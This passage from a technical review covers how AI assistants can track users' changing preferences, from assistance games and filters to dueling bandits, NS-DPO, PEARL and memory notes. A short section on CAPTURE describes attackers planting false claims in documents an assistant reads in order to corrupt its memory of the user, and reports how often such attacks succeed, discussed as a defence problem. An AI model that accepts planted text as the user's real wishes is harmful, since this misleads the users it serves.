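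To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses and tried eight models of their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than real people, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. The model they chose combined imitation with planning.

They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained in two stages, first to predict what people would build and then to imitate an expert helper. This resembles the early stages of training a chatbot. Working with the simulated person, the assistants produced these results:

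| Assistant | Person's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions to build the house with AssistanceZero than alone. The assistant learned from corrections without special training. For example, when it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed others at the same height.

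This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals. However, Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game. The goals were also unusually clear because each participant had a plan to follow that never changed during the game.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which could see the task, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. This would reward the assistant for asking useful questions and reward it less for merely seeming successful. But the method would need realistic simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that using a larger language model to play the user did not produce significantly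 better assistants when the researchers only told the model to play the role, but it helped when they first trained the model to imitate real users.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical guarantees for assistance games in which the person's preference can differ in every round. Over enough rounds, its algorithms earn on average at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The result doesn't apply directly to ordinary users, because the person has to follow an algorithm too and the assistant has to see the reward after each round.

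The guarantee also requires that the sequence of preferences be fixed before the game begins. It would cover a user who wants salad on weekdays and pizza at weekends, even if the assistant didn't know this in advance, but not a user who comes to dislike salad because the assistant keeps ordering it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences depend on earlier rounds.

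## What it means for a person's goals to change

A user who stops liking salad because an assistant keeps ordering it really has changed their preferences. But people also change their answers because they misread a question or never had a firm opinion. An assistant should respond differently in each case, so it needs a way to tell them apart.

### Ten answers about dinner

Suppose the meal assistant asks a user to choose between a salad and a burger once a week for ten weeks. The user picks the salad five times and then the burger five times. As before, a user picks the meal that suits their goal 88% of the time.

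| What might have happened | Probability of these ten answers |
|---|---|
| The user had the same goal throughout | 0.88⁵ × 0.12⁵ ≈ 0.000013 |
| The user answered at random | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 |
| The user switched from health to taste after week five | 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28 |

The answers are about 21,000 times as likely if the goal switched as if it stayed fixed. Even for a learner that assumes a switch in only 1% of weeks, the odds of a switch after week five against no switch are more than 200 to 1.

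A learner that assumes a fixed goal ignores the order of the answers, so it ends up assigning a 50% probability to health. It would reach the same result if the user had alternated between salads and burgers, although random answers would explain that pattern better than a single switch would.

The order shows that something probably changed after week five, but it doesn't show what. The user may have reached their target weight, the weather may have turned cold, or the assistant may have started listing burgers first.

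### Six reasons for a different answer

*Response instability* means giving different answers to the same question at different times, for whatever reason. *Preference drift* is a change in what the person wants. Random error produces instability without drift, and other causes of instability are harder to classify from the answers alone.

| Reason | Everyday case | Data that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
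| Random error | The user taps the wrong picture | Answers differ as often within ten minutes as they do a month apart |
| Different context | The user wants a salad at lunch and a burger after football | The old answer returns whenever the old context does |
| Preference constructed while answering | The user has never tried either soup and picks the one with the nicer description | Rewording or reordering the question changes the answer |
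| New information about how to reach a fixed goal | The user learns that the salad dressing is full of sugar | The user goes back to salad when offered a sugar-free dressing |
| Change of goal | The user stops trying to lose weight and wants to enjoy food more | Choices change across many meals and stay changed in different contexts and wordings |
| Influence by the system | The assistant keeps listing burgers first, and the user develops a taste for them | Users who get menus in a random order do not change in the same way |

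Influence overlaps with the other reasons because it concerns what caused a change. An assistant can influence a user by telling them about the sugar, or by showing them burgers when they are hungry. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, so evidence of influence alone doesn't show that the assistant did anything wrong. Randomised menus can reveal an average effect across many users, but not what a particular user would have wanted without the influence.

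### Separating error from change

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, estimates random error by asking the same question twice in one short session, mixed in with many similar questions. The method assumes that nobody's true preference changes within a session, so any disagreement between the two answers must be a mistake. If the error rate is e, the answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

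P(disagree) = 2e(1 − e)

Suppose a user contradicts themselves in 18% of sessions, which implies an error rate of 10%, and their answers a month apart disagree 40% of the time. With a 10% error rate, two answers disagree 18% of the time if the preference has stayed the same and 82% of the time if it has reversed. The preference must therefore have reversed in about a third of cases.

Birnbaum asked 22 people to choose between gambles, presenting each choice twice in each of 30 sessions. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences changed. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more often between sessions that were further apart, which random error alone would not explain.

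An assistant that records only how often a user picks each meal will miss such changes. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) use simulated choices to show that overall proportions are often not enough to identify what produced them. Suppose a user spends a third of the year ranking salad above pizza above curry, a third ranking pizza above curry above salad, and a third ranking curry above salad above pizza. Over the year, they pick salad over pizza, pizza over curry, and curry over salad, each two-thirds of the time. The user looks irrational, although their ranking was consistent at every moment.

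Birnbaum's method can't identify the cause of a change. If a user is always hungry on Fridays, the method will treat their Friday preferences as true preferences that differ from their Monday ones. The assistant can attribute the difference to hunger only if it records when the user last ate.

### Preferences that people form while answering

People often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than recalling one they already had. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on this. In one classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described its results in terms of survival rather than deaths, although the probabilities were identical.

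In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish constructed preferences from *non-attitudes*, which are answers people give when they have no opinion. They examined 44 cases in which a person rated exactly the same chatbot exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

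Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preference, a person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which impression the person had at the time. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a genuine view that was still unsettled. However, the researchers had to judge what each exchange could plausibly mean to people, and they looked only at ratings they already knew to be inconsistent.

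People also rated pairs of differently worded requests with the same meaning. About 17% of the time, the same person's harm ratings for the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a more technical version.

Averaging may not remove these inconsistencies. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent.

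Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone changes their answers. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, chose one from each pair, and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant, after choosing a response about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate" even though it contained factual errors.

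Participants had little reason to care about these unfamiliar texts, and they couldn't see the two responses side by side when they explained their choice. Most people would notice if they ordered a salad and got a burger. Wu reports that in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time.

Answering a question can also create a lasting preference. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, particularly if their original preference was weak. A user who picks one of two unfamiliar soups almost at random may therefore come to prefer it and pick it again next month. Consistent answers are good evidence that the user has a preference now, but weaker evidence that they had it before the assistant asked.

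### Forecasting one's own tastes

People often predict badly what they will want later, so asking them is an unreliable way for an assistant to anticipate change. *Projection bias* is the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will. For example, someone who shops while hungry may buy more snacks than they will want the next day.

One simple model treats a forecast as a weighted average of the person's present and future tastes:

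Predicted value = α × present value + (1 − α) × future value

If α is 0, the forecast is accurate, and if α is 1, the person assumes that nothing will change. Suppose a hungry user values a burger 2 units more than a salad tonight but will value it 2 units less at tomorrow's lunch. With α = 0.6, they predict that they will value the burger 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 units more than the salad tomorrow, so they order the burger for lunch and regret it.

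A person's choice can also change over time when the options and their information stay the same. Kanwal and Tran review research on *present bias*, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards. On Sunday, a user may order salads for the coming week, then want a burger every evening. If this happens every week, the user has one pattern of preferences when planning and another when eating, rather than a goal that changes each Monday. The assistant can learn both patterns by asking the same question on Sunday and just before dinner.

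When a user predicts what they will want, the assistant should therefore record the time and the user's state, and later compare the prediction with what the user actually wanted. If a user often orders too much food when hungry, the assistant can suggest that they eat before planning the week's meals.

### New facts and new goals

Decision theory has traditionally assumed that people's preferences stay fixed, as Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) note in *Preference Change*. This assumption still allows people to change their choices when they learn something. Philosophers call a preference *derived* if it follows from another preference and a belief, and *fundamental* if no other preference justifies it. If a user switches from salad to soup after learning about the sugar in the dressing, their derived preference has changed but their wish to be healthy hasn't.

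New information can also change a fundamental preference. Suppose a user watches a film about pig farming and starts caring about animals for the first time. The film taught them facts, but it didn't show them a better way to achieve something they already wanted. So when a user's choices change just after they learn something, their goal may have changed too.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that researchers could explain apparent changes in taste without assuming any fundamental change. On their account, people who follow fashion always want social distinction, but they need new clothes once the old ones stop being distinctive. A broad enough goal can explain almost any change this way. But saying that the meal assistant's user has always wanted a good life wouldn't help the assistant choose dinner. The assistant needs a description of the goal specific enough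 to predict the user's next choice, and it has to revise that description when the predictions fail.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

A person's feedback can change even when their goal stays the same, because they expect more as the learner improves. Knox and Stone suspected this in 2009, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested it with a virtual dog. Participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told them the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and its first two runs matched that description.

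On the third run, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. Participants rated each step from −50, for severe punishment, to 50, for the highest reward. People who had seen a bad dog gave the first step of this run an average of +10, while those who had seen an alright dog gave it −18 and those who had seen a good one gave it −11. Everyone had the same instructions, so the difference came from what they had seen the dog do before.

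MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour:

Advantage = value of the action − average value of current behaviour

Suppose a health-conscious user values a salad at 2 units, pasta at 1 and a burger at 0. If the assistant nearly always orders burgers, the user will give pasta a score of about +1 and a burger 0. Once the assistant nearly always orders salads, the user will give pasta −1 and a salad 0. A learner that averages these raw scores will estimate the value of all three meals as 0.

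MacGlashan and colleagues developed COACH, an algorithm that makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. It doesn't assume that an action always deserves the same score. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, an earlier method that learns to predict a trainer's approval, sometimes unlearned good behaviour. In one test, the robot had received a burst of rewards for staying still near a ball. A single further reward then lowered its estimate of how good staying was, and it drove off.

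The advantage formula doesn't fully explain the dog experiment. An alright dog that keeps taking its usual route is neither better nor worse than before, so the formula predicts a score near zero, but the actual score was −18. Participants may have expected the dog to improve and punished it for failing to.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) turns ratings into comparisons to deal with raters' changing standards. The data came from 50 people who continuously rated agents learning three visual games for five or ten minutes each. Similar behaviour often received very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early and expect results later, though tiredness or lapses of attention could also make ratings inconsistent.

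The method takes ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, and compares every pair, treating differences of less than 5% of the rating scale as ties. If the person's standard stays the same for those five seconds, subtracting one rating from another cancels it out. In the meal example, early ratings rank pasta above a burger and later ones rank a salad above pasta, so the learner recovers the correct order.

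Ji and Chen trained some agents on reward models fitted to these comparisons and others on reward models fitted to the raw ratings. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the comparison method did better in all three games. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse in one game. A second version, which decided each comparison by a vote across all 50 people's reward models, gave the best results in every game.

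Comparing only ratings given within a few seconds of each other removes the effect of shifts in the user's rating standard, but it doesn't show when a goal has changed. If the user starts to care more about taste than health, comparisons from before and after the change will contradict each other. Pref-GUIDE still combines them into one reward model.

### Changing answers about who should get a kidney

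*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied changes in people's answers to a moral question: which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a random order so that people would be less likely to remember them.

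Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. On average, participants gave a different answer from their usual one to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time. They were more consistent on easy questions, where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, than on questions where the features were more evenly balanced.

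Participants who considered more features or took longer to answer were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability was more than random noise. The effect of difficulty is weak evidence for this, since the Bradley–Terry model also predicts more random errors when two options are close in value. The study's design would allow repeats within a session to be compared with repeats across sessions, as in Birnbaum's method, but the 6–20% figure combines them.

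The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased. Random errors can make models fitted to only 60 answers disagree, but they wouldn't normally cause more disagreement over longer gaps, so some people's priorities probably shifted.

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures, which produced four groups:

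| Group | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | They relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | They did the same, but began by considering more features |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | They kept considering many features in much the same way |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | They considered many features and kept changing how much each one mattered |

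AI models had more trouble predicting the answers of the least stable people. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors for every group. In three of four tests, the individual networks' predictions for the least stable group got significantly worse as the number of questions since training increased.

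The study covers at most two weeks, and participants who completed all five sessions took about eight days on average. It therefore provides better evidence about short-term instability than about lasting changes in goals. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary cases, and doctors making real decisions might be more consistent. Most participants dropped out or failed the checks, and those who remained may have been unusually careful.

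Even a much longer record of choices might not show which changes an AI system should follow. Keswani and colleagues think it should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore those caused by tiredness or distraction. But both kinds of change can produce the same choices. Someone who considers five features on Monday and two on Friday may have worked out what matters most to them, or may just want to finish the survey. Someone who keeps changing their answers may not have formed a view yet, or may be weighing each difficult case afresh.

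Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. This would help, but Wu's participants gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, so explanations can mislead too. In the kidney study, the people with the most stable answers tended to report using more features than their choices suggested.

The reason for a change affects how a system should learn from it. If somebody has thought the question through and changed their mind, the system should give their recent answers more weight. If their answers changed only because they were tired, the extra weight would make its predictions worse.

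## Methods for tracking a changing preference

A learner can give recent answers more weight by letting its confidence fade a little between answers. Suppose the meal assistant assumes a 5% chance that its user switches between caring about health and caring about taste before each new answer. It then updates its belief in two steps, a procedure engineers call a *filter*:

1. It allows for change. If the probability of health was p, it becomes 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p).
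2. It applies Bayes' rule to the new answer, as before, with an 88% chance that the user picks the meal that suits their goal.

After a long run of salads, the belief in health settles at about 99%. If the user then starts picking burgers, it changes as follows:

| Answer | Belief in health after allowing for change | Belief after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First burger | 94% | 69% |
| Second burger | 67% | 22% |
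| Third burger | 25% | 4% |

A learner that assumes a fixed goal returns to even odds only after the user has picked as many burgers as salads, whether that is ten or a hundred. The filter reacts faster because its belief is never above 95% when a new answer arrives. It also recovers from slips. If the user picks one burger by mistake and then a salad, its belief that the user prefers salad goes back up to 94%.

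With a switching rate of 1% instead of 5%, one stray burger lowers the belief only to 92%, but the assistant needs three burgers instead of two before it favours taste.

### Windows and discounts

A filter needs a list of possible goals and a rule for how people move between them. A *sliding window* needs neither, because the learner uses only the latest w answers. Christiano and colleagues used this method when they trained game-playing agents on only the latest 3,000 comparisons.

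A short window makes the estimate noisy, and a long one makes it out of date. Suppose the chance that a user picks salad over a burger is near one half and rises by 0.01 with each answer. If the assistant estimates this chance from the share of salads in the window, its expected squared error is roughly:

Error = 0.25 / w + (0.01 × (w − 1) / 2)²

The 0.25 / w term is the noise from having only w answers. The other term is the lag, which arises because the answers in the window are (w − 1) / 2 steps old on average and the user's preference has moved by 0.01 at each step.

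| Answers in the window | Error from noise | Error from lag | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 2 points | 22 points |
| 17 | 12 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| 40 | 8 points | 20 points | 21 points |

The best window is about 17 answers. It shrinks to about 6 if the user changes five times as fast and grows to about 80 if they change a tenth as fast. The designer seldom knows in advance how fast the user will change.

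*Discounting* keeps every answer but multiplies its weight by a number γ, slightly below 1, each time a new answer arrives. With γ = 8/9, it gives exactly the same lag and noise in this example as a 17-answer window. The choice between the two methods therefore matters less than how quickly old answers lose influence.

### Detecting a change

Windows and discounts discard old answers even when nothing has changed. The alternative is *change-point detection*, in which the learner keeps all its answers until it finds evidence of a change, then starts again. This suits abrupt changes better than gradual ones. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) gives a musical example of each. Someone's taste in genres may drift with the seasons, or it may seem to change abruptly because another person has started using the same account.

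One of their methods keeps a window of recent answers for each pair of options and compares the older half with the newer half. Suppose the meal assistant looks at the last 20 choices between salad and a burger, and resets if the number of salads in the two halves differs by more than five. If the user's preference reverses, from 88% salad to 12%, the test detects it 92% of the time when the change falls exactly between the two halves. If the chance of salad falls only to 60%, the test detects it just 7% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more partial changes but cause more false alarms, each of which throws away good data.

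The method also has to keep asking about pairs that seem settled. Ten meals make 45 pairs. If the assistant spends a tenth of its questions on monitoring, it returns to each pair once every 450 questions and needs 9,000 questions to fill each pair's 20-answer window.

Another of their algorithms, Beat the Winner Reset, is more practical for a menu. It shows the current favourite beside one challenger until either has won a set number of times. This number grows slowly as the favourite keeps winning and resets when the favourite loses. If choices are 88% reliable, the number starts at 5 and reaches 12 after nine straight victories, so a long-standing favourite is harder but not impossible to replace. The designer must know how clearly the best meal beats the others.

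### Why feedback has to continue

None of these methods can detect a change without new evidence. If the meal assistant's user stops answering, the probability the filter assigns to health falls from 99% to 67% after ten steps and 56% after twenty. The growing uncertainty is correct, but the filter can't determine which preference the user now has.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that without feedback after acting, a system makes errors in proportion to its running time, even if the user's preference changes only once. Suppose a user will switch from salad to burgers at a random point during 100 meals. Without feedback, the best plan is to switch halfway, which gets 25 meals wrong on average. A system that receives feedback on its first mistake can correct itself after one bad meal, if the feedback makes clear what the user now wants.

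The tracking error also depends on how often people answer. If the chance of choosing salad moves by one percentage point a day, an assistant that asks daily can track it with a typical error of 15 points. If it asks weekly, the preference moves seven points between answers, and the typical error is 26 points even with the best window.

The assistant must also try things it doesn't expect the user to like. A system that shows only reviews about price, for example, will get little evidence that a shopper has started to care about durability. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) presents a system that summarises product reviews and learns from ratings which topics a shopper cares about. When a simulated shopper's interests shifted steadily, the system's estimate lagged behind. The estimate recovered better when the system chose review sentences with some randomness than when it always chose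 the highest-scoring ones.

### Training a language model on dated answers

The methods so far track one preference at a time, but Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to a whole language model. Their method, *non-stationary direct preference optimisation* (NS-DPO), uses a Bradley–Terry model in which rewards depend on time. It trains the language model as in ordinary DPO, but multiplies each comparison's contribution by γ raised to the power of the comparison's age. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from 50 steps ago counts for about 8% as much as a new one.

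The guarantee assumes that every comparison has a date, that each period supplies enough comparisons, and that the designer knows an upper limit on how much preferences change in total. It also covers only a simplified kind of policy. Under these assumptions, the bound on the loss from outdated or noisy answers shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed with fixed preferences. The total change in preferences must also stay the same over the longer period those comparisons cover. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, the total change grows with the data and the bound stops shrinking.

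To test NS-DPO, Son and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model labeled the early comparisons and another labeled the later ones. They checked how often the trained model agreed with the newer preferences on pairs it had not seen. When the switch came late and affected most of the labels, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points. When the preferences stayed the same, the two methods did equally well.

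Another experiment simulated gradual change by blending survey opinions from the United States with those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, while methods that did not account for time scored around 55%. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

These results show that discounting helps when the designer chooses a suitable rate. But in one set of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from when the preferences switched, which a designer wouldn't normally know. NS-DPO produces a model that matches preferences at the end of the data. To track changes after release, designers have to collect new answers and train the model again.

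### How well any learner can do

Researchers study the limits of tracking with *dueling bandits*, a simplified problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two of K options and sees which one the person prefers. The learner's *regret* is the total amount it loses by not showing the best option. *ANACONDA* (2022) explains why regret must be measured against the best option at each moment. Suppose a user prefers salad for the first half of the year and burgers for the second. Always serving salad does about as well as any other fixed choice, but the user gets the wrong meal half the time.

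Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove how fast regret must grow over T rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

- √(SKT), if preferences stay fixed within each of S periods;
- V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), if choice probabilities drift by a total of V.

The sliding window gives a rough idea of where the second bound comes from. With the best window, the typical error grows with the cube root of the drift per round, V/T. Adding this error over T rounds gives T × (V/T)^(1/3), or V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) lists a bound with the same powers of drift and time for an earlier discounting method.

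Saha and Gupta's algorithm achieves both rates. It gives each option a weight that rises when the option does well, and after every round it redistributes a small share of the total weight among all the options. This keeps the weight of a long-neglected option from shrinking to almost zero, much as the filter's first step keeps the assistant from becoming certain. But the designer must know S or V to set the algorithm up. If S is unknown, the regret bound worsens from √(SKT) to S√(KT), which is four times as large when there are 16 periods.

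These guarantees are of little use for a single user with a short history. With ten meals and four periods, √(SKT) is about 632 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.06 per round. Over 100 rounds it is about 63, which is more than the learner's maximum possible loss of 50.

A learner might do better by ignoring changes that don't matter, such as a user's seventh and eighth favourite meals swapping places. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, count a shift as significant only when sticking with any one option would lead to high regret. They ask whether a learner can achieve low regret without knowing how many such shifts there will be.

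In general, a learner can't identify a safe option from comparisons alone, even when one exists. In one counterexample, each round uses one of two rankings at random. One ranks salad first, soup second and burgers last, and the other reverses the order. Soup is always almost as good as the winner, so the learner could safely serve it every time. But across the two rankings, every comparison comes out 50–50, so the learner can't tell that soup is the safe choice. Its worst-case regret over T rounds is at least T/8.

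Tracking becomes possible if the person's preferences satisfy two conditions at every moment. Suppose the person ranks salad above soup and soup above burgers. First, the margin by which salad beats burgers must be at least as large as the margin of salad over soup and the margin of soup over burgers. Second, it must be no larger than those two margins added together. The counterexample breaks the second condition because salad barely beats soup and soup barely beats burgers, yet salad always beats burgers.

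People whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model satisfy both conditions, even if their rewards keep changing. The hurried readers in Xing's example do not, because they pick B over C far more reliably than they pick A over C. A bad response model can therefore distort the estimate of what someone wants now and also make change harder to track. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) relaxes the conditions somewhat by allowing cycles among the lower-ranked options, provided that the favourite beats each of them by at least as much as any other option does.

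### PEARL and selective forgetting

Discounting weakens everything the learner has inferred, including what is still true. A user who switches from salads to burgers may still be allergic to nuts, and other users of the same system may not have changed at all. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is meant to forget only what has become unreliable.

PEARL chooses one of several responses to show a user, who then rates it. A small neural network predicts the rating, while a separate calculation tracks the system's uncertainty, based on how much evidence it has about different kinds of response for different kinds of user. Normally this uncertainty only shrinks. PEARL lets it grow when a prediction is surprisingly wrong, mainly for users and responses similar to those in that prediction. The increase is proportional to the square of the error, and the uncertainty can't exceed its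 starting level.

The system also keeps a running average of its errors for each user:

New average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and PEARL's average error for a user is 0.1. If PEARL predicts 0.8 and the user gives 0.2, the latest error is 0.6 and the average rises to 0.45. PEARL then explores more for this user by giving a larger bonus to responses whose predicted ratings are uncertain. As its predictions improve, the average falls and it goes back to choosing the response with the highest predicted rating.

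Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models. To simulate a change of mind, they reversed some users' ratings, so that the best response became the worst. The table shows average ratings, rescaled to 0–100, after ten passes through the data.

| Method | 25% of users reversed | 50% reversed | 75% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.8 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
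| Model that never updates | 60.4 | 54.1 | 48.0 |
| Highest predicted rating, with updates | 63.1 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 64.9 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| PEARL | 65.1 | 64.1 | 66.7 |

When half the users reversed their preferences, the best sliding window scored 56.0, the best discount 61.4 and the best version with full resets 62.1. When no users changed, PEARL scored 68.1 and choosing the highest predicted rating scored 68.4, so PEARL's caution lowered its score by only 0.3.

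Each user had only about three interactions on average, so the system saw the same ones repeatedly over the ten passes. After one pass, which is closer to real use, PEARL was clearly ahead only when 75% of users had reversed their preferences. With 50% there was no significant difference, and with 25% PEARL did worse than choosing the highest predicted rating. In a test where preferences changed over three passes and then settled, selective forgetting added only 0.2 points by the end.

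The experiments also don't test the case of the user with the nut allergy. They reverse all of a changed user's ratings and keep everyone else's the same, so they show that PEARL can work when some users change, but not that it can separate one person's outdated preferences from their current ones.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove a regret bound whose main term for tracking change depends on the number of users who change, not the total number of users. The proof assumes that total change is limited, rating noise is well behaved, the system's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and its average error settles when a user is stable. Stable users add little regret only if the system already predicts them well. With figures from the experiment, the term for changed users is about 161,000 over 50,000 interactions. Each interaction can add at most 1 to the regret, so this term exceeds the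 maximum possible total of 50,000. The proof therefore does little to explain why PEARL worked in practice.

### Tests with real changes of mind

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated drift. Saha and Gupta used random walks, Son and colleagues switched reward models, and Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions. This is partly because data is lacking. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mostly provide static snapshots of what users want.

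In simulations, researchers know the true preference at every step, but with real people they can usually check only whether a tracker predicts the next answer. That test can favour a tracker that mistakes a temporary lapse for a changed goal. If a tired user picks burgers three evenings in a row, a filter that adapts to those choices will predict the third burger better than one that doesn't, even if the user's goal is still to eat healthily. The probability it assigns to the health goal falls from 99% to 4%, as it would after a real change of mind. PEARL has the same problem, since one careless rating can raise its error average as much as a sincere one.

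Somebody can also exploit a tracker by planting false evidence, for instance in a document that an assistant reads. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on rules that judge a new claim only by where it came from and how long ago the assistant last confirmed the belief it contradicts:

Share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

δ measures how much planted claims differ from genuine ones on those two features, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). If δ = 0.2, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted claims must reject at least 70% of genuine changes. In tests, a memory that favoured recent statements followed 86% of genuine changes, but 52% of attacks on it succeeded.

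Using more of the user's history can help, and so can asking the user. Hossain and colleagues prove that a question is worthwhile if the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is lower than the error rate of the best rule that doesn't ask. Asking is a good defence against planted text. It works less well against fatigue, because a user who is too tired to choose carefully may also be too tired to think about the question.

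## Assistants whose users change their minds

A numerical filter needs a list of possible goals. Health and taste are enough for the meal assistant, but an assistant that talks with somebody for months hears about their job, family, allergies and sense of humour, and no designer could list every goal these might involve. Assistants built on language models therefore usually keep notes about the user in ordinary words and read the relevant ones before responding. When the user changes their mind, the assistant has to determine which notes to revise.

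### Notes as a belief about the user

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, treat these notes as the assistant's belief about the user. They write down the same two steps as a filter, allowing for change and then applying Bayes' rule, but only as a guide to what good notes should contain. Their system never calculates a probability. Instead, a language model reads the history and writes records with four parts. For the meal assistant's user, they might look like this:

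| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers salad to burgers | Chose salad in 14 of 15 weeks | Weekday dinners | Active |
| Wants oat milk | Asked for it once | That delivery only | Active |
| Avoids bread | Said so in January | All meals | Superseded in April, when the user started eating it again |
| Likes spicy food | Said so in March | All meals | Retracted in June, when the user asked the assistant to stop using this |

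The evidence partly takes the place of a probability, since 14 choices count for more than one remark. The scope keeps the assistant from ordering oat milk forever. The status distinguishes a preference that has changed from one that the user has withdrawn but may still hold. An assistant that overwrote or deleted old notes would lose that distinction.

Overwriting a note also destroys the record of what used to be true. In one test in *PACMI* (2026), a language model that rewrote its notes in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about earlier facts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping enough evidence to undo a premature change, because a remark that conflicts with a note may reflect an error, a real change or a different context.

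The assistant also has to notice the conflict. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions breaking a leg. The assistant should then stop suggesting cycle routes, even though the two remarks don't contradict each other. Chao and colleagues examined a memory system called LightMem on 400 such cases. When the new information arrived, the system retrieved the outdated note 60.5% of the time, but it flagged only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

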